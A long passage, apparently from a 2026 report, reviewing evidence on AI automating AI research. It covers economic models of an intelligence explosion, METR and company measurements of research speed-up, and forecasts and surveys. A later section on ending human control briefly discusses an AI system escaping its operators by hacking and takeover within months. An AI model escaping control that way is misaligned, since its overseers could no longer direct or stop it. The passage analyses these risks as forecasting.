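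Chan and colleagues' result holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. r accounts for only one of the four frictions they list, diminishing returns. They consider the evidence on compute mixed, and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect but fairly favorable to an explosion. They have no direct evidence on fixed delays. They conclude only that an explosion is consistent with what researchers know, not that one is likely.

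### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

How much a shortage of compute would slow research depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

The ceiling could still be high. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. But progress can't keep accelerating once it hits the ceiling, because ideas continue to get harder to find while research effort no longer grows.

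Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case would require of r:

| σ | Effect of adding researchers when compute is fixed | When progress runs away |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Research effort can grow without limit | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Research effort grows, but more slowly than the number of researchers | r above 3, if compute counts for two thirds of research effort |
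| Below 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | Only if ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to start an explosion. Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case a reasonable baseline. That case divides their estimates of r by three, which lowers the central ones to between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues start from the same estimates but get the opposite result, because the two analyses make different assumptions about whether compute holds research back.

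Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. They therefore appear to have been using compute in place of researchers. On this reading, σ is about 2.6, so compute and labor replace each other easily, and an explosion is at least possible.

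Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, rather than compute in general. The best models had grown so much that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily use labor instead. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is about −0.1. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions.

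The two results conflict because Whitfill and Wu made a different assumption in each about what researchers need compute for, and their data can't show which is right. The first result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.6 to 0.9, below the threshold.

The second result has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest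 on experiments.

Better software doesn't automatically remove the limit that compute places on experiments. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but if it also makes the best models more powerful for the same compute, an experiment that matches their capability still uses the same share of a company's chips. Learning more from small experiments would help. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might extend this method. Chan and colleagues say more data is needed to show the limits of such predictions.

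### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

The model with L = CA also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

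A software-driven intelligence explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, machines become extremely productive at some tasks, but humans slow progress on the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of compute is spread over more tasks, and the artificial workforce never grows. Full automation isn't necessary, provided that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks quickly enough.

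Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses for testing, and the mix of tasks inside an AI company could be quite different.

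The return on efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Three of the four studies behind the efficiency figure found annual growth of 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold. The fourth, which excludes improvements that appear only at large scale, found growth of about 9% a year.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for identifying which input matters most, which was efficiency growth. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

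His model leaves out compute for experiments, so its results don't bear on the dispute about σ. It also treats a machine that chooses research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker. If such judgment is worth more than a large number of ordinary researchers, the model understates the chance of an explosion.

### How strong is the loop now?

Models that begin with full automation can't show whether today's partly automated research is close to sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out by tracing how one improvement in AI contributes to further improvement. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score.

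Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of research effort yields about one doubling of efficiency (r ≈ 1). Self-improvement can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points double the effective amount of research, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the productivity gain over the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. When Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The researchers think the staff's figure is probably too high, and research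 also depends on compute, so the true gain in research was probably smaller.

This suggests that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but the result depends heavily on annual efficiency growth, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than they assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

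The average over 16 points also doesn't show any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point now adds more to research than it used to, as AI does more of the work. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Passing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. AI may be especially good at speeding up parts of the process that are easy to check, such as writing the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, its speed can only double, and further progress then depends on parts that AI helps with less. Ord similarly concludes, using mathematics, that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether growth will run away, because returns can change later.

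An acceleration could also be narrow. Machines could keep getting better at making algorithms efficient while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check or needs new data from the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

Revenue and investment create a slower feedback loop. Better AI brings in more of both, which pay for more chips and data. The assumption of fixed compute therefore becomes less realistic over longer periods, and progress might keep accelerating even if software improvements alone could not sustain the acceleration.

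Experiments could replace some of the guesswork in these estimates. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues add cheaper options, such as running the experiment with AI researchers instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times. Testing whether a discovery made on small models still works on the largest ones will remain expensive, because it takes as much compute as training one of the largest models, which few organizations can afford.

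## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

Models of self-improvement assume that machines will be able to do AI research. Researchers can check how far this is already true by giving AI systems research tasks and comparing the results with people's. Companies can also record how much of their own research AI does. The tests are easier to interpret because everyone knows the task and the scoring, but testers tend to pick tasks that a computer can mark. Company records cover messier work, but each company decides what to count and what to publish.

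### How long a task can AI finish?

The task lengths Tadepalli used come from METR, which pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

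METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this length measures how hard a task is. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for twelve hours. The agent's chance of success also varies between twelve-hour tasks, rather than being even for each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

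*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons have grown faster in recent years, as Tadepalli's 131-day doubling time shows. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks two years later.

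By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 31 that take people eight hours or more. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements beyond that were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

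An agent with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily take over two days of an employee's work. The people METR times are new to each task, and someone who knew the project would finish sooner. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the overall quality of their work.

### Research with a fixed goal

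Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing certain checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the original code had, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. Comparing Claude with a skilled person is more informative because both start from the same code.

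AI systems have improved just as quickly at repeating other people's research. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. PostTrainBench tests a harder task, post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Chan and colleagues cite PostTrainBench as evidence of how long a research task AI can now complete.

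In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents also had to think of the experiments. They worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. In such studies, a strong model learns from a weak model's answers, many of which are wrong, and researchers measure how close it gets to the score it would reach with correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct answers, a strong model that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

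Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%. In the example above, those results would mean scores of about 65% and about 79%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for two people in an ordinary week, but their compute cost only about $18,000.

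The study's main weakness is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones companies sell. Agents that can test many ideas against a single automatic score may find methods that work in one experimental setup but few others. People also chose the problem and designed the scoring, which is a large part of research.

### Research that depends on judgment

An automated system described in *Nature* in March 2026 did more of the research process. It came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers judged the paper by the workshop's ordinary standard. But workshops generally accept less finished work than the conferences that host them, and a paper can be acceptable without helping anyone build better AI. Chan and colleagues call the system an early proof of concept.

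Another approach is to give a model a question whose answer human researchers have found but not yet published, so it can't have learned the answer in training. In "shadow evaluations" in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different answer strictly, but they also know best which mistakes to look for.

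Companies have released stronger models since then, so these failures could be out of date. Two tests from other organizations suggest that the weakness remains. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, as METR's own staff do. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

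Anthropic has also tested judgment in smaller decisions. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, gave Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

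Those moments favor the models, because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that scored 64% on one set and 20% on the other would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. That would be impressive for a machine, but not good enough to put the model in charge. The judge may also share some blind spots with the models, since all are versions of Claude.

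### What companies record about their own work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Before February 2025, when the company introduced its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than theirs in late 2025 and is now about as good.

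The share of code written by AI shows how little typing people still do, but an engineer might direct every step. Anthropic's measurements from September 2026 are more revealing because they show how closely people supervise the work. AI completed 26% of research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. People were more closely involved in the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help, and sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person. It is a follow-up to the company's first report on the subject in September.

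| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

These figures seem to conflict with METR's. By METR's measure, the best public model in the spring could complete half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at slightly more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like OpenAI's that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much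 more slowly than those forecasts implied.

Part of the gap comes from how each organization defines task length. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so a three-hour job for one of them might take a newcomer a day or more, and METR times newcomers. OpenAI also had to estimate the lengths and success rates, while METR timed people on most of its tasks. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Real research tasks often have unclear goals and depend on other people's work, and METR found that agents do worse under such conditions. Naam is right that OpenAI's numbers are a better guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can do now. METR's are more useful for comparing models over several years.

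Naam's second point is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's table. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At these success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Both findings can be true, because agents have become much more likely to complete a long task but still fail too often on shorter ones for people to stop checking their work.

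### From lines of code to faster progress

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. The share of code that AI writes, each person's output and the pace of AI progress are different quantities, and a large rise in one may bring only a small rise in another.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI can speed up only 80 of them. Even if AI makes those 80 hours instant, the other 20 remain, so the project is at most five times faster. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

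Writing code is only part of research. If it took up half of a 100-hour project and AI now does 80% of it instantly, 60 hours remain, and the project is about 1.7 times faster. Some of the new code may not save any time, because nobody would have written it by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent that long on them, so Claude didn't save it four years of work.

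Anthropic reports that it has already run into such a bottleneck. Once Claude was writing most of the code, people couldn't review it quickly enough. The company now also has Claude check every change for bugs. When it tried this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Output per person is difficult to measure too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that researchers still more than doubled their total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

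Another method is to ask staff how much more they produce with AI. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in 2026 was the median answer in a March poll of 130 people in its research teams, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they could produce without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated their own gain at about twelvefold on average. Those answers came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR considered them very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

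OpenAI asked its researchers a less direct question about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. A team of ten that would accept being cut to six to keep its agents is treating each person with agents as worth at least 1.7 people without them. That is far less than the gains Anthropic's employees report. The companies and questions differ, but people may also answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing colleagues.

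Experiments measure people's speed directly instead of relying on their own estimates. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. Critics of AI productivity claims have often cited this result, but the tools tested are now well over a year old. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 but could no longer get a reliable answer, because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too low.

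In METR's next study, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI. They had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months after Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This compares only the two models, and the total benefit of working with AI could be much larger. But the task had a fixed goal and an automatic score, the kind of research that AI is best at, so the gap between the models might be smaller in other work.

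### Has AI progress sped up?

METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025.

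Since that date, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. The later result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those models make it much harder to defend the conclusion that there was one jump, when Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably reach that conclusion.

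METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, but considers that estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, the use of AI has by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

We can compare this with estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. They would have to work much more than twice as fast, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five times as fast, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eight. Anthropic had said that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it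 observed, which Redwood interprets as about 40 times. The last column assumes that each further doubling would require the same multiple again.

| Estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace | Staff speed-up needed for a pace of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 3.4 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 4.9 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 17 times |

Anthropic's estimate looks too high. It would require a 17-fold gain, but its staff reported only a 12-fold gain in October, and even that is probably exaggerated. The two lower estimates fit better, and they suggest that staff work perhaps three to five times as fast as they would without AI. The comparison leaves out any research that AI does without speeding up a particular person, though METR heard that such work was still a small part of the total.

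The evidence for a doubling has other weaknesses. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. A faster pace also doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold at which it would keep accelerating on its own.

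Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered the most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a plausible reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. It also criticized Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

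METR's researchers looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of compute or data, and found no strong evidence of a serious obstacle. They aren't confident about this, because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail.

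## Forecasts and surveys of researchers and the public

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier in November 2026. Unlike a test result, a forecast combines a person's knowledge, hunches and private information into one date or probability, and nobody else can check every step. Readers can still check how similar forecasts turned out and whether forecasters who agree reached their dates independently.

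### How the old dates turned out

In a passage that Vinge quotes, I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so the forecast failed, but Good had expressed only mild confidence. Someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect almost half of them not to happen.

Moravec was more confident. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes him as saying in 1988 that he was sure computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. That prediction also failed. In Elon University's *Superhumanism*, a set of excerpts from a later profile, he predicts that by around 2040 there will be no job that people can do better than robots. This prediction is harder to meet because it covers nursing and plumbing as well as office work, and robots lag well behind the systems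 that write software.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Vernor Vinge*, in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, lists this as a failure because the abstract of his essay says "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. But Vinge gave the range to be more specific about dates, and it has four years left. His forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 2020. He also wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, but hardware kept improving.

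Kurzweil dated the singularity to around 2045, according to the archived encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*. Whether he proves right will depend on whether he meant superhuman AI or people merging with machines. Many forecasters now expect superhuman AI before 2045, but there is little sign so far of such a merger.

A website that collects only mistakes can't show how often forecasters are right. Mistakes in the other direction are also easy to find. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and that the industry would have that much in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her main assumptions held up remarkably well, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. Small errors about growth rates can shift a forecast by many years. A goal twenty doublings away takes twenty years to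 reach if each doubling takes a year, but ten if each takes six months.

Most recent short-range forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions, including his own, with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what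 they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, but they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Succession depends on both AI's capabilities and its economic effects.

Nobody has shown much skill at forecasting decades ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, which is impressive but still covers less than a year.

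### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but thought it probably would not happen that soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave his median as 2028 and said other team members had later medians. It described the scenario as closer to a case in which progress is faster than in 80% of possible outcomes.

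The group has since changed its dates several times, and it has used different milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
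- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| February 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2029 to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
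| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported the December forecast, which came from a new model and put superintelligence about seven years later than the scenario had. In February, the group judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in *AI 2027*, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). A writer for the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers. The group estimated that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted.

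The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved them slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also conceded that their original method, extrapolating METR's time horizons, had a huge weakness, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would qualify an AI as an Automated Coder.

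The largest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, it had been the part of the scenario that lagged furthest behind. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

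They then used several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives the second half of 2027, as does extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision. Staff estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

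Most of these methods depend on figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate their productivity or METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates will be wrong. When a model assigns a 4% probability to something that then seems to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, though they call their explanations of its failure preliminary. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although they strongly urge companies and governments to slow it down.

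Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He thinks the METR report should not have surprised people who had taken the companies' statements seriously, and worries that some are now overreacting. Many of the November revisions were responses to that one report, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of revisions made for separate reasons.

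### Replacing researchers, beating experts and ending human control

These forecasts concern different events, though people often call them all "timelines". SAR concerns a single occupation. A company might reach it with systems that design excellent experiments but negotiate badly or can't run a supply chain. Reaching SAR would largely settle the design claim, but not the claims about speed, power or purpose.

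TED-AI requires much broader ability than SAR. Mowshowitz expects it to follow SAR quickly, since a company could put its artificial researchers to work on building it. This expectation depends on the speed claim, and if that claim is false, TED-AI could arrive years after SAR.

TED-AI would not by itself end human control, because people could keep the authority to direct such systems and switch them off, at least while alignment and security held. People could also lose control before TED-AI exists, if a system good at programming and hacking escaped its operators, or if officials came to depend on machines too much to overrule them.

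Eli Lifland, who led the November update, said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who found such statements confusing because some people use them as a euphemism for extinction and others to mean something like gradual disempowerment. Another commenter asked what would follow if people had lost control three months earlier.

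Mowshowitz distinguishes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. Humanity could pass that point without noticing, which makes forecasts of it hard to make and hard to score. He thinks this could realistically happen in 2027, though he considers it unlikely. He reports that Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within six to twelve months.

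### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys reach more people than forecasting groups do, and their forecast dates have also moved closer. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts has since asked much larger groups when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

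These dates depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 2098. That is 56 years after the date for doing every task better and more cheaply, though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The dates also depend on the analysis, because respondents give only a few probabilities for particular years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then choose how to combine the curves.

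AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In its 2023 wording, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Roughly half of those who judged the argument gave it at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Because the argument assumes that AI already does nearly all research, a person could agree with it and still expect AI to take a century to reach that point.

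In the 2024 survey, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts released them in September 2026.

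Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard study, reports how people who had come to hear about the danger answered a version of the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Different wording and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but people who worry about extinction are also more likely to attend an event about it.

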